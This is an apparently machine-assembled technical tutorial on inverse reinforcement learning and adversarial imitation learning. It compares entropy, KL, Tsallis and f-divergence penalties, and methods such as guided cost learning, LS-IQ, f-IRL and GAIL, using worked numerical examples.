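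The inferred reward is also wrong. For example, an expert might take the safe road 80% of the time. If the safe road is worth 1 and a successful shortcut 3, the model gives the safe road a probability of at most 21%, however large the penalty for failure. To fit the expert, the model would have to assign a successful shortcut a reward of 0.31 or less. It would then attribute the expert's caution to indifference about arriving early rather than fear of an accident.

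*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended the maximum entropy principle to cases where information is revealed over time. Causal entropy leaves out the entropy of the state transitions, and it doesn't condition an action on later states, which would reveal the action's outcome.

This changes one term in the algorithm's backward pass. The 2008 approximation scores a random outcome by log E[exp V(s′)], while the causal version uses E[V(s′)]. The first is never smaller than the second. The two are equal when transitions are certain, and the gap widens as the outcomes become more spread out. With the causal version, the shortcut in the example is worth −48.5 and the model practically never takes it. A value of about −3.8 for a failed shortcut now explains the expert who chooses the safe road 80% of the time.

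### When the objective is a likelihood

As shown earlier, inverse reinforcement learning with an entropy term maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions. That derivation averaged over the expert's true occupancy, but a recorded log is only a sample. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) establishes when the equivalence between inverse reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood still holds on a sample.

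They multiply the entropy by a temperature β. In their setting, which has a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the soft-optimal policy is exp((Q_r − V_r)/β). Let J(r) be the most reward plus entropy that any policy can expect under reward r. The min-max objective tries to make J(r) minus the expert's recorded return as small as possible. For any single trajectory,

J(r) − Σ r(s_t,a_t) + Σ δ_t = −β Σ log π_r(a_t|s_t),

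where δ_t = V_r(s_{t+1}) − E[V_r(s′)] is the difference between the value of the state that actually came next and the value the agent could expect. It measures luck. One more term of the same kind covers the starting state.

Luck averages to zero over the expert's true distribution, so with unlimited data the two objectives are the same apart from the factor β. The best reward then minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(expert‖learner), between the expert's trajectories and the soft-optimal trajectories for that reward. With a finite log, the two objectives still agree if the starting state is fixed and all transitions are deterministic, because every δ_t is zero. Otherwise the luck in the log doesn't cancel, and the objectives differ by the sum of the δ_t.

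One exception is the class of rewards β log π(a|s), for which the soft value is zero in every state. The state that a random transition leads to therefore doesn't affect the soft value, so min-max inverse reinforcement learning over these rewards is exactly behavioural cloning on any logged dataset.

The correction can also make the loss non-convex. The min-max loss is convex in the reward, but the correction subtracts some soft values, which are convex too. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step example. The agent starts in state x and can either move to state y for certain or gamble, ending up in x or y with equal probability. In the second step, one action earns θ_x in x or θ_y in y, and the other earns nothing. The log contains one run, in which the expert gambled, landed in y and took the rewarded action.

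The negative log-likelihood of that run is 1.29 at (θ_x, θ_y) = (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2). Halfway between them, at (−1, 3), it is 1.64. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so the negative log-likelihood is not convex, and an algorithm that improves the reward step by step could stop at a poor solution.

The two objectives also assign opposite values to x from the same run. When both weights are limited to the range from −5 to 5, the min-max objective gives x the lowest value allowed, because it counts only the reward collected, which came from y. Its learner takes the certain move to y 92% of the time, although the expert gambled. The likelihood objective uses the choice itself. An expert who wanted to be in y could have gone there directly, so the gamble suggests that x is attractive. This objective therefore gives x the highest value allowed, and its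 learner gambles 79% of the time.

The likelihood version therefore explains this log better, but the min-max version is easier to solve. With more runs, the luck averages out and the two versions converge. Ziebart and colleagues mentioned the nonconvex likelihood in a footnote in 2008. They suggested first fitting the model to the recorded features, then running the resulting policy in the decision process to get estimates with less noise from the transitions. The later comparison with copying actions covers how many demonstrations each version needs.

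### Estimating the normalising constant from samples

Both passes of the algorithm need the transition probabilities and a list of states, and neither is available for a robot arm with a camera. The likelihood still contains Z(θ), a sum over every possible trajectory.

Guided cost learning, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2016, estimates this sum from samples. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives it from importance sampling. Suppose it is easy to draw trajectories from some other distribution q. Give each one the weight

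w(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / q(τ),

where R(τ) is its return under the current reward. The average weight estimates Z, and the weighted average of the features estimates the model's features, which is the hard half of the gradient.

In the two-action problem with rewards log 4 for A and 0 for B, suppose q picks each action half the time. Each draw of A then has four times the weight of a draw of B, so the weighted share of A comes out near the correct 80%. But if q picks A only 1% of the time, a sample of 100 contains no A in 37% of cases, making the estimated share zero. One A in the sample gives about 80%, and two give 89%. With 10,000 draws, the estimate is typically within about two percentage points of 80%.

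The remedy is to keep q close to the distribution it approximates. After each change to the reward, guided cost learning trains q with a few steps of reinforcement learning on reward plus entropy. These steps needn't find the best policy, because the weights correct for the remaining difference between q and that distribution, so the method doesn't solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time the reward changes, as the older algorithms do.

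Finn and colleagues also mixed an approximation of the expert's trajectories into q. This matters because the likelihood rises with the reward of the expert's trajectories, and only the estimate of Z holds that reward down. If no sampled trajectory resembles the expert's, the algorithm can raise the reward of the expert's trajectories without limit while its estimate of Z hardly changes.

Guided cost learning starts from the 2008 form of the model, so it is also restricted to deterministic transitions. It also relied on a reward architecture and two regularisers suited to the goal-reaching tasks on which Finn and colleagues tested it. The comparison data is now a weighted sample that comes largely from the learner itself, which makes the method similar to adversarial imitation.

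### Other convex penalties

The strength of the entropy term sets the scale of the inferred reward. At temperature β, the 80/20 expert's choices imply a reward gap of β log 4 between A and B, so doubling the temperature doubles the gap inferred from the same behaviour. Replacing entropy with another function changes more than the scale of the inferred reward.

Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow any strongly convex penalty Ω on the action probabilities in each state. Strongly convex means that the function curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola, which guarantees a single best policy for every reward. Negative entropy is one such penalty. Their main result is an explicit reward that makes the expert's policy the best one:

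r(s,a) = Ω′(a) − Σ_a′ π_E(a′|s) Ω′(a′) + Ω(π_E),

where Ω′(a) is the derivative of Ω with respect to the probability of a, taken at the expert's policy in state s.

To see why it works, average this reward over the learner's actions in s and subtract the learner's penalty Ω(π). What remains is −D(π‖π_E), with

D(π‖π_E) = Ω(π) − Ω(π_E) − Σ_a Ω′(a) · (π(a|s) − π_E(a|s)).

This is a Bregman divergence. It measures how far Ω at the learner's policy lies above the tangent at the expert's policy, so it is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. A learner that maximises reward minus penalty therefore minimises its total divergence from the expert, which it does by copying the expert in every state.

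When Ω is negative entropy, the reward is log π_E(a|s) and the divergence is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π_E). So fitting the reward to unlimited data minimises the forward KL divergence, while training on the finished reward minimises the reverse one in the states that the *learner* visits. That would protect against covariate shift if the expert's policy in those states were known. The recorded demonstrations don't contain it, so the reward has to be approximated. Jeon and colleagues estimate the reward by training a discriminator against the learner's samples.

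Their main alternative to ordinary entropy is Tsallis entropy,

k/(q − 1) · (1 − Σ_a π(a|s)^q),

which approaches k times the ordinary entropy as q approaches 1. For q = 2 and k = ½, the derivative Ω′(a) is just the probability of a. The 80/20 expert then implies a gap of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 between the two rewards, and the divergence is half the squared difference in probabilities.

The two penalties differ most when B never appears, as in the log of ten choices that happened to contain none. Under ordinary entropy, only an infinite gap matches that log, whereas under this Tsallis penalty a gap of 1 is enough to rule B out. But any larger gap produces the same behaviour, so the data don't determine the gap's exact size.

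Tsallis penalties are harder to compute with because, according to Jeon and colleagues, the best policy has a known closed formula in terms of its Q-values only for ordinary entropy and a few special values of q. But they derive closed forms of the entropy and the divergence for Gaussian policies, which are common in robot control. When they compared pairs of Gaussian policies, they found that as q rises from 1 to 2, the mean and variance must match more closely for the divergence to be small.

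### Distance from a reference policy

Using ordinary entropy means assuming that an expert with no preferences would choose every action equally often. The rewards inferred under this assumption depend on how the actions are listed. Suppose the two-action problem had two buttons for B that did the same thing, and the expert pressed each 10% of the time. The expert's behaviour would be the same as before, but the gap between the reward for A and the reward for either button would be log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.08, instead of 1.39.

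A reference policy π_ref makes the assumption explicit. It replaces the entropy term with −β · KL(π‖π_ref), so that the learner pays for departing from the reference. With one state, the learner maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)).

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier to keep the total at 1, gives

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

The policy reweights the reference policy's action probabilities according to the reward. Over many steps, it is π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q_r(s,a) − V_r(s))/β), where V_r(s) is now β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q_r(s,a)/β). In the problem with two B buttons, the gap returns to 1.39 if the reference picks A half the time and each B button a quarter of the time.

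Splitting the logarithm in the KL penalty shows that the problem is the same as an entropy-penalised one with reward r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s). The reward inferred from the expert under the KL penalty is therefore the reward inferred under an entropy penalty, minus β log π_ref(a|s). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define entropy relative to a fixed measure on the actions, so their results also cover a KL penalty whose reference policy is the same in every state.

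At temperature 1, the 80/20 expert gives a gap of log 4 ≈ 1.39 under entropy. With a reference that picks A 70% of the time, the gap is

log(0.8/0.7) − log(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.54.

The expert's behaviour hasn't changed, but the reference already accounts for odds of 7 to 3, so the reward only has to account for the rest. If the reference matches the expert, the reward gap is zero. If the reference picks A 90% of the time, the gap is negative, and the same expert seems to prefer B. If the reference never picks an action that the expert uses, no finite reward can explain the expert's behaviour.

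| Penalty on the policy, with no penalty on the reward | Learned gap, r(A) − r(B) | Distance from the expert that training on the reward minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.39 | KL(π‖π_E) |
| Tsallis entropy, q = 2 and k = ½ | 0.60 | Half the squared difference in probabilities |
| KL to a 70/30 reference | 0.54 | KL(π‖π_E) |
| KL to an 80/20 reference | 0 | KL(π‖π_E) |
| KL to a 90/10 reference | −0.81 | KL(π‖π_E) |

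The reference changes the reward but not the distance in the last column, because it adds only a linear term to Ω, and a linear term equals its own tangent. Tsallis entropy changes both the reward and the distance.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) places the 2008 method in this family. That method chooses the distribution over trajectories that stays closest to the environment's own transitions while matching the expert's features. A related method, relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, stays close to the distribution a chosen baseline policy would produce. The two methods coincide for a uniform baseline, but only if all trajectories have the same length.

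The condition on length matters because entropy and the KL penalty from a uniform policy differ by a constant at every step, which is log 2 (about 0.69) when there are two actions. If every run lasts equally long, the constants cancel. If a run ends on arrival, each extra step adds up to 0.69 of entropy, so a driver who loses 0.5 units of reward per step could gain by never arriving. This is how Z can be infinite even when every reward is negative, a possibility that Ziebart and colleagues mention. A KL penalty from the uniform policy gives no such bonus for extra steps.

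A learned reward is therefore meaningful only together with the penalty used to infer it. A learner that maximises the 0.54 reward with an ordinary entropy bonus chooses A 63% of the time. A learner that maximises the 1.39 reward with a penalty for departing from the 70/30 reference chooses A 90% of the time, because that reward already includes the reference's preference for A and the penalty adds it again.

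## Penalties on the reward and the distances they induce

With the expert at 80/20 and the comparison held at 50/50, each choice of ψ gives a different reward and a different measure of the distance between the two behaviours.

### Rewards built from a few features

The simplest ψ is a hard limit that allows only a small class of rewards. Abbeel and Ng's rewards are weighted sums of features, w·f(s), with squared weights that sum to at most 1. The expert's advantage over the learner is w·(f_E − f_π), where f_E and f_π are their average features. It is largest when w points along the gap between the two averages, so the distance is the length of that gap. With the features "chose A" and "chose B", the gap is (0.3, −0.3), the best reward is about (0.71, −0.71) and the distance is 0.42.

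In each round, their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. Once no weights give a margin above a chosen tolerance, some mixture of the listed policies matches the expert's features to within that tolerance.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Umar Syed and Robert Schapire, 2008) changed the limit on the reward weights. It assumes that every feature is desirable, so the weights can't be negative, and requires them to sum to 1. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes this approach as a game in which an adversary selects the reward and the learner must do as well as the expert under it. The adversary puts all the weight on the feature where the learner falls furthest short of the expert,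 and that shortfall is the distance.

The shortfall can be negative. If the expert scores 0.6 for safety and 0.5 for speed, and the learner scores 0.7 and 0.6, the learner outperforms the expert by 0.1 under every permitted reward. The same improvement is an error of 0.14 under Abbeel and Ng's distance, because their class also includes rewards that penalise safety.

Both distances need only a few averages, so a few demonstrations can be enough. But they don't measure anything the features leave out. Suppose a driver passes a tree one metre to the left half the time and one metre to the right the other half. The driver's average offset from the tree is zero, and so is that of a learner that drives straight into it. If offset is the only feature, the distance between the two is zero, and the driver scores no higher than the learner under any reward in the class.

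Adding the square of the offset as a second feature fixes this case, since the square averages 1 for the driver and 0 for the learner. But each extra feature adds another average to estimate from the same log. With one feature for each state-action pair, the estimates are as poor as the ones that made exact matching useless.

### Limits on size and slope

A looser limit allows any reward between −1 and 1. The best reward is then +1 wherever the expert goes more often than the comparison and −1 wherever it goes less often, which gives (+1, −1) in the example. The expert's advantage is the sum of |ρ_E − ρ_π|, here 0.6. Half of that sum is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two behaviours' probabilities for the same event.

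This reward uses only the sign of each difference. An expert who chose A 51% of the time would produce the same (+1, −1) as one who always chose it, and the signs flip as soon as the learner chooses A more often than the expert. The reward also gives no guidance when actions are continuous. If the expert steers at 3.00 degrees and the learner at 3.01, their actions never coincide, so the sum is at its maximum of 2, just as it would be if the learner steered at 30 degrees.

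Total variation is still useful for analysis, and Ke and colleagues connect it to DAgger, which asks the expert for actions in the states the learner visits. Over T steps, the total variation between the learner's and expert's trajectory distributions is at most T times the average total variation between their action distributions in those states.

Limiting the slope of the reward solves the problem with steering angles. A reward is Lipschitz with constant 1 if it changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance between two state-action pairs. The resulting measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It is the least work needed to rearrange the learner's occupancy into the expert's, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. With angles in degrees, a learner at 3.01 is 0.01 away from the expert and a learner at 30 is 27 away, so the reward can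 rise towards the expert. If A and B are one unit apart, the best reward in the example is (0.5, −0.5), up to an added constant, and the distance is 0.3.

However, someone has to choose how to measure distance. Two car positions half a metre apart are close on a map even if there is a kerb between them, so a reward that is Lipschitz in map distance can't drop sharply at the kerb. Changing the units of one sensor changes which differences matter most. A slope limit is also hard to impose on a neural network, so practitioners usually penalise the slope at sampled points instead.

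### Squared penalties and the missing action

A squared penalty makes the reward grow with the difference between the behaviours. Its effect depends on how heavily it counts each state-action pair. Garg and colleagues' IQ-Learn starts from a penalty averaged over expert data. With ψ(r) = ½E_E[r²], setting the derivative for each pair to zero gives

ρ_E − μ − ρ_E · r = 0, so r = 1 − μ/ρ_E.

In the example, the reward is 0.375 for A and −1.5 for B. The distance is half the χ² divergence Σ (ρ_E − μ)²/ρ_E, or about 0.28.

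B gets the more extreme reward because the expert rarely takes it, so the penalty on r(B) is light. If the expert never takes B, there is no penalty on r(B), but the objective still rises by half a unit for each unit that r(B) falls, so the best reward for B is minus infinity. In a large problem with few demonstrations, the same problem affects nearly everything an untrained learner does, because almost none of it appears in the demonstrations.

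Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, analyse a remedy that Garg and colleagues had already used in practice, which is to average the squared reward over an equal mixture of expert and learner data:

ψ(r) = c · (½E_E[r²] + ½E_π[r²]).

The same calculation now gives

r = (1/c) · (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. With c = ½ and the comparison at 50/50, the reward is about 0.46 for A and −0.86 for B. If the expert never takes B, its reward stops at −2.

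Completing the square shows why, because it turns the objective into a regression with a target reward of +2 for every expert sample and −2 for every learner sample. The best fit is an average of these targets, so it must lie between −2 and +2. In the example, about 62% of the A samples in the mixture come from the expert, so the best fit for A is 0.62 · 2 − 0.38 · 2, or about 0.46 using the unrounded shares.

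As a side effect, the remedy makes ψ depend on the learner as well as the reward. Ho and Ermon's argument for swapping the maximum and minimum still works, since ψ is linear in the learner's occupancy, but the learner now maximises r + (c/2)r² plus entropy instead of r plus entropy. With c = ½, the reward term is r + r²/4, which increases with r from −2 to 2, so it ranks single actions in the same order as r but with different gaps between their values. Al-Hafez and colleagues can correct for this with an extra learned function, but it made little difference in their tests.

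Bounding the reward also bounds the Q-function. With γ = 0.99, every Q-value lies between −200 and 200, so LS-IQ clips its training targets to that range. LS-IQ also uses the range to set the value of the end of an episode. When a simulated robot falls over, the episode ends, and IQ-Learn counts everything afterwards as zero. A learner that stays upright but moves unlike the expert receives nearly −2 at every step, so falling can have the higher estimated value. LS-IQ instead treats a fall by the learner as earning −2 at every step forever, which gives it a value of −200.

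Al-Hafez and colleagues tested these two changes on Humanoid, a standard benchmark robot simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine. With both changes, the learner mastered the task, and the Q-values of falls went to −200. With clipping alone, those Q-values averaged between −2 and −6, and some runs failed. Without either change, Q-values exploded and scores varied widely between runs.

The main comparison used five of these robots, with 1, 5, 10 or 25 demonstrations and five runs per setting. The experts' scores ranged from about 3,300 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, to about 12,300 on HalfCheetah. LS-IQ matched or beat IQ-Learn, SQIL and two adversarial methods. SQIL gives expert data a fixed reward of 1 and learner data 0. LS-IQ did about as well when the demonstrations contained only states and it had to infer the actions with a model trained on the learner's own experience.

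This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture, because IQ-Learn's practical version already used it. Much of the gain came from setting the Q-value target for all expert data to the maximum, 200 in the Humanoid settings, instead of estimating it from the next state. Al-Hafez and colleagues justify this change only by intuition and acknowledge that it biases the solution. The Humanoid test is better evidence that keeping values within a known range helps than that the mixture does.

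### A formula for a whole family

The χ² divergence and total variation are both f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0,

D_f = Σ ρ_E · f(ρ_π/ρ_E).

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, show that a penalty on the reward can produce any of these divergences. In terms of rewards, the penalty is

ψ(r) = E_E[f*(−r) + r],

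where f* is the convex conjugate of f. Subtracting it from E_E[r] − E_π[r] cancels the expert's average reward and leaves −E_π[r] − E_E[f*(−r)]. Maximising this separately for each state-action pair gives D_f, and the best reward is −f′(ρ_π/ρ_E).

Taking f(u) = ½(u − 1)² gives back ½E_E[r²]. Two other choices give the two directions of the KL divergence:

- Reverse KL, KL(learner‖expert): f(u) = u log u − u + 1, with best reward log(ρ_E/ρ_π).
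- Forward KL, KL(expert‖learner): f(u) = u − 1 − log u, with best reward ρ_E/ρ_π − 1.

For small rewards, both penalties are close to ½E_E[r²]. A learner that behaves much like the expert therefore gets nearly the same reward under all three penalties, and the rewards differ mainly when the behaviours are far apart. The reverse-KL reward falls without limit where the learner visits but the expert doesn't. The forward-KL reward never falls below −1, but it rises without limit where the expert visits and the learner hardly ever does.

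The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric alternative. It sums the KL divergences from each behaviour to the average of the two (some definitions halve the total). The table shows all of these choices for the same expert and comparison as before.

| Limit or penalty on the reward | Distance from the expert | Best reward for A, B | Reward for B if the expert never takes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
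| Weighted features, squared weights sum to at most 1 | Length of the gap in average features | 0.71, −0.71 | −0.71 | Ignores whatever the features omit |
| Weighted features, weights non-negative and sum to 1 | Largest shortfall on any feature | 1, 0 | 0 | Also needs features known to be desirable |
| Values between −1 and 1 | Twice the total variation | 1, −1 | −1 | Ignores the size of a difference |
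| Slope of at most 1 | Wasserstein-1 | 0.50, −0.50 | −0.50 | Depends on what counts as close |
| ½E_E[r²] | Half the χ² divergence | 0.375, −1.5 | No lower limit | Explodes where expert data are missing |
| ¼E_E[r²] + ¼E_π[r²] | Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π)²/(ρ_E + ρ_π) | 0.46, −0.86 | −2 | Learner maximises r + r²/4, not r |
| E_E[exp(−r) + r − 1] | Reverse KL | 0.47, −0.92 | No lower limit | Can drop part of what the expert does |
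| E_E[r − log(1 + r)] | Forward KL | 0.60, −0.60 | −1 | Can fill gaps that the expert avoids |
| E_E[r − log(2 − exp(−r))] | Jensen–Shannon | 0.26, −0.36 | −0.69 | Can do either, depending on the problem |

### Two ways round a tree

Every f-divergence in the table is zero when the learner matches the expert exactly, so if an available policy can do that, the choice of divergence affects only how training proceeds. Ke and colleagues examine the case where no available policy matches the expert and the choice also affects the final policy.

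In their example, the expert steers left or right around a tree with equal probability, but the learner's steering follows a bell curve of fixed width. Minimising the forward KL makes the expert's actions as likely as possible, which puts the curve's peak at the average of left and right, so the learner drives at the tree. The reverse KL heavily penalises steering where the expert never steers, while ignoring one of two equally common routes adds only log 2 to the divergence, so the learner picks a side. Researchers call the first behaviour mode-covering and the second mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

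The same thing happens with three actions: left, right and straight on. The expert goes left half the time and right the other half. Suppose the only policies available are "always left", "always right" and a mixed policy that goes left 30% of the time, right 30% and straight on 40%.

- The forward KL is infinite for "always left", which never goes right, and 0.51 for the mixed policy.
- The reverse KL is 0.69 for "always left" and infinite for the mixed policy.
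- The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.43 for "always left" and 0.33 for the mixed policy, so it also selects the policy that hits the tree 40% of the time. If the mixed policy went straight on 80% of the time, its divergence would be 0.85 and "always left" would win.

Ke and colleagues checked every available policy in a problem of this form and in a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square. Minimising the reverse KL produced a policy that used one of the expert's routes, while minimising the forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence produced policies that fell between the routes. When they varied the randomness of the learner's actions in the three-action problem, the Jensen–Shannon results were between those of the other two divergences, and the reverse KL policy kept to one route except at high noise.

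Ke and colleagues' tests on MuJoCo robots are much weaker evidence. The reverse-KL version scored higher than the Jensen–Shannon version on three tasks and about the same on the other three. But the experts were trained policies that did each task in only one way, so the tests couldn't show whether the learner would choose between routes. Training also kept getting stuck until they mixed in 20% of the true reward, which an imitation learner wouldn't normally have.

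*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* reports that researchers often prefer the reverse KL because averaging between modes can be dangerous. The preference depends on the purpose, though. If some drivers pass a tree on the left and others on the right, a traffic simulation needs both routes, but a learner trained with the mode-seeking reverse KL might reproduce only one. A learner whose steering distribution can have two peaks could copy both routes under either divergence.

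The reverse KL is also hard to estimate. Ke and colleagues estimate a divergence by training a function to tell expert samples from learner samples, and the ideal function for the reverse KL is unbounded. They warn that estimating it correctly may take exponentially many samples.

### Separating direction from state matching

Behavioural cloning also minimises a forward KL, but only between the expert's and the learner's action choices in the expert's states. Adversarial methods compare whole occupancies, so they also push the learner to visit the states the expert visits. Ghasemipour and colleagues asked whether adversarial methods outperformed behavioural cloning because they matched states or because their divergences were more mode-seeking.

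Their general method, f-MAX, trains a learner to minimise a chosen f-divergence between occupancies. They compared its reverse-KL version with cloning and with FAIRL, a variant intended to minimise the forward KL. If the direction of the divergence were the main cause, FAIRL should have done about as badly as cloning. These are the average scores from 2019 with four demonstrations, using each policy's most likely action:

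| Simulated robot | Cloning | Reverse KL | FAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that matching the expert's states explains most of the advantage. Their conclusion is supported by the scores with 32 demonstrations, where both methods came close to DAgger, which was designed to deal with the mismatch in states. The size of the gap is less certain, because the cloned Walker policy scored 726 with 32 demonstrations, less than half its score with four. That suggests the cloning baseline could have been better.

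FAIRL is also a poor test of the forward KL. Its reward is (ρ_E/ρ_π) · log(ρ_π/ρ_E), whose average over the learner's behaviour equals minus the forward KL, but reinforcement learning holds the reward fixed while it improves the policy. In the two-action example, a learner at 50/50 receives a FAIRL reward of −0.75 for A and +0.37 for B, so it would choose A less often and move away from the expert. The reward increases with ρ_E/ρ_π only while that ratio is below about 0.37, though ratios that low are probably common early in training on a robot.

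Ghasemipour and colleagues adopted this reward because the simpler one, ρ_E/ρ_π, averages 1 for every learner and so seemed uninformative. That average is constant only if the ratio is recalculated for each new policy. If the ratio is held fixed at its values for the 50/50 learner, the simpler reward is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so it correctly favours A.

Tuning further complicates the comparison. Both methods penalised the slope of the discriminator, the classifier that separates expert samples from learner samples. The penalty's weight ranged from 2 to 16 for the reverse KL and from 0.01 to 0.5 for FAIRL, so the methods differed in more than their divergence. Ghasemipour and colleagues say that either method can outperform the other with enough tuning.

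*Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation* (2020) compared both KL divergences with total variation and an adversarial objective on four MuJoCo tasks. Both KL versions needed a cap on the size of each gradient step to produce usable results, and could still produce suboptimal policies after laborious tuning. This fits the table, where the rewards for both KL divergences are unbounded in at least one direction.

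### Differentiating the distance directly

In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) test the forward KL more cleanly by calculating how the divergence changes with the reward itself and comparing only the states that the expert and learner visit. Under the maximum-entropy model, raising the reward of one state makes every trajectory through it more likely, along with the other states on those trajectories. The effect on another state depends on how often the two occur together, as measured by the covariance of their visit counts.

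Applying the chain rule to all states gives the gradient of the divergence with respect to the reward's parameters θ:

(1/(αT)) · Cov(Σ_t h(u(s_t)), Σ_t ∇_θ r_θ(s_t)), where u(s) = ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s).

Here α is the temperature, T is the number of steps, ρ_E(s) and ρ_π(s) are how often the expert and learner visit state s, and the covariance is over the learner's trajectories. The choice of divergence affects only the function h, which is −u for forward KL, 1 − log u for reverse KL, and −log(1 + u) for Jensen–Shannon. All three decrease as u increases, so gradient descent raises the reward of trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the learner.

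In the example, suppose that A and B each lead to a separate state and that every run lasts one step. With a 50/50 learner and α = 1, a gradient step of size 1 moves A's reward in the right direction, raising it by 0.30 under the forward KL, 0.35 under the reverse KL and 0.15 under Jensen–Shannon. The forward KL step is the same as the first step of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, because in this case both methods minimise the same divergence.

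The gradient that Ni and colleagues call exact relies on Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 trajectory model, which is correct only when transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed. Ni and colleagues also found that the gradient carried little information when the learner was still far from the expert. In the benchmark runs, they therefore calculated the covariance over an equal mixture of expert and learner trajectories, which introduces a bias until the learner matches the expert.

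On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, with 1, 4 or 16 demonstrations, all three versions of f-IRL reached between 85% and 98% of the expert's score. On Ant with one demonstration, the forward KL reached 82%, Jensen–Shannon 77% and the reverse KL 63%. With 16 demonstrations, they reached 84%, 73% and 81% respectively. Each figure averages only three runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. But the results support Ghasemipour and colleagues' main conclusion, because a forward-KL method that matched the expert's states did as well as the others on the first three robots and better on Ant with one demonstration.

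When Ni and colleagues ran f-MAX with the reverse KL, it scored 94% on Hopper with one demonstration, but only 49% on Walker2d, 71% on HalfCheetah and 60% on Ant. They found the original implementation extremely sensitive to its settings. They also had it compare only states, so these results aren't directly comparable with the 2019 scores.

Unlike f-MAX, f-IRL keeps a reward that can train a new policy. Ni and colleagues used f-IRL to learn a reward and a policy from one demonstration, then discarded the policy and trained another from scratch on the finished reward. Averaged over the three divergences, the new policies' scores were 93% of the expert's on Hopper, 88% on Walker2d, 102% on HalfCheetah and 82% on Ant.

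## The learner's own behaviour as comparison: adversarial imitation

In most of the examples so far, the comparison stayed at 50/50. Adversarial imitation uses the learner's own latest behaviour instead, so the comparison changes with every policy update. The best-known method of this kind is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon derived from their duality theorem. It takes its training procedure from generative adversarial networks, where one neural network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones.

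### GAIL's training loop

GAIL trains a policy and a discriminator D(s,a), whose output lies between 0 and 1. Both start with random weights, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator to increase E_E[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)], which pushes its output towards 1 on the expert's pairs and towards 0 on the learner's.
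3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D(s,a)), which is higher the more the pair looks like the expert's.
4. Improve the policy a little on that reward by reinforcement learning.

A discriminator with unlimited data and training would output D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). For the expert who chooses A 80% of the time, that gives:

| Learner's probability of A | D for A, B | Reward for A, B |
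|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62, 0.29 | 0.96, 0.34 |
| 70% | 0.53, 0.40 | 0.76, 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.47, 0.67 | 0.64, 1.10 |
| 100% | 0.44, 1 | 0.59, no upper limit |

The reward favours A until the learner chooses A 80% of the time, and B above that. But the policy has to change slowly, because a learner that fully maximised the first row's reward would always choose A. The next reward would then favour B without limit, so the learner would switch to always choosing B, and it would keep alternating forever.

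Ho and Ermon take one gradient step on the discriminator in each round, then update the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies in the states just visited. They chose TRPO mainly because estimates of the policy's gradient are noisy.

### Why this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence

In terms of rewards, GAIL's penalty is

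ψ(r) = E_E[r − log(1 − exp(−r))]

when every reward is positive, and infinite otherwise. As with the earlier f-divergence penalties, subtracting it from E_E[r] − E_π[r] leaves

E_E[log(1 − exp(−r))] − E_π[r].

If we set D = 1 − exp(−r), or equivalently r = −log(1 − D), the expression becomes E_E[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)], which is the objective the discriminator maximises. Training the discriminator is therefore a search for the best reward under this penalty.

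Because of the penalty, raising the reward of an expert pair adds less to the first term the higher the reward already is. Going from 0.1 to 1 adds 1.89, from 1 to 2 adds 0.31, and from 2 to 3 adds 0.09. At pairs the learner also visits, each extra unit of reward lowers the objective by one unit through the second term.

Substituting the best discriminator gives

Σ ρ_E log(ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π)) + Σ ρ_π log(ρ_π/(ρ_E + ρ_π)).

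Each denominator is twice the average of the two occupancies, so taking out the factor of 2 gives the sum of the KL divergences from each occupancy to that average, minus 2 log 2. The total is the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus a constant, or 0.10 − 1.39 = −1.29 in the example with a 50/50 learner. Subtracting log 2 from GAIL's rewards of 0.96 and 0.34 gives the rewards listed earlier for this divergence, 0.26 and −0.36.

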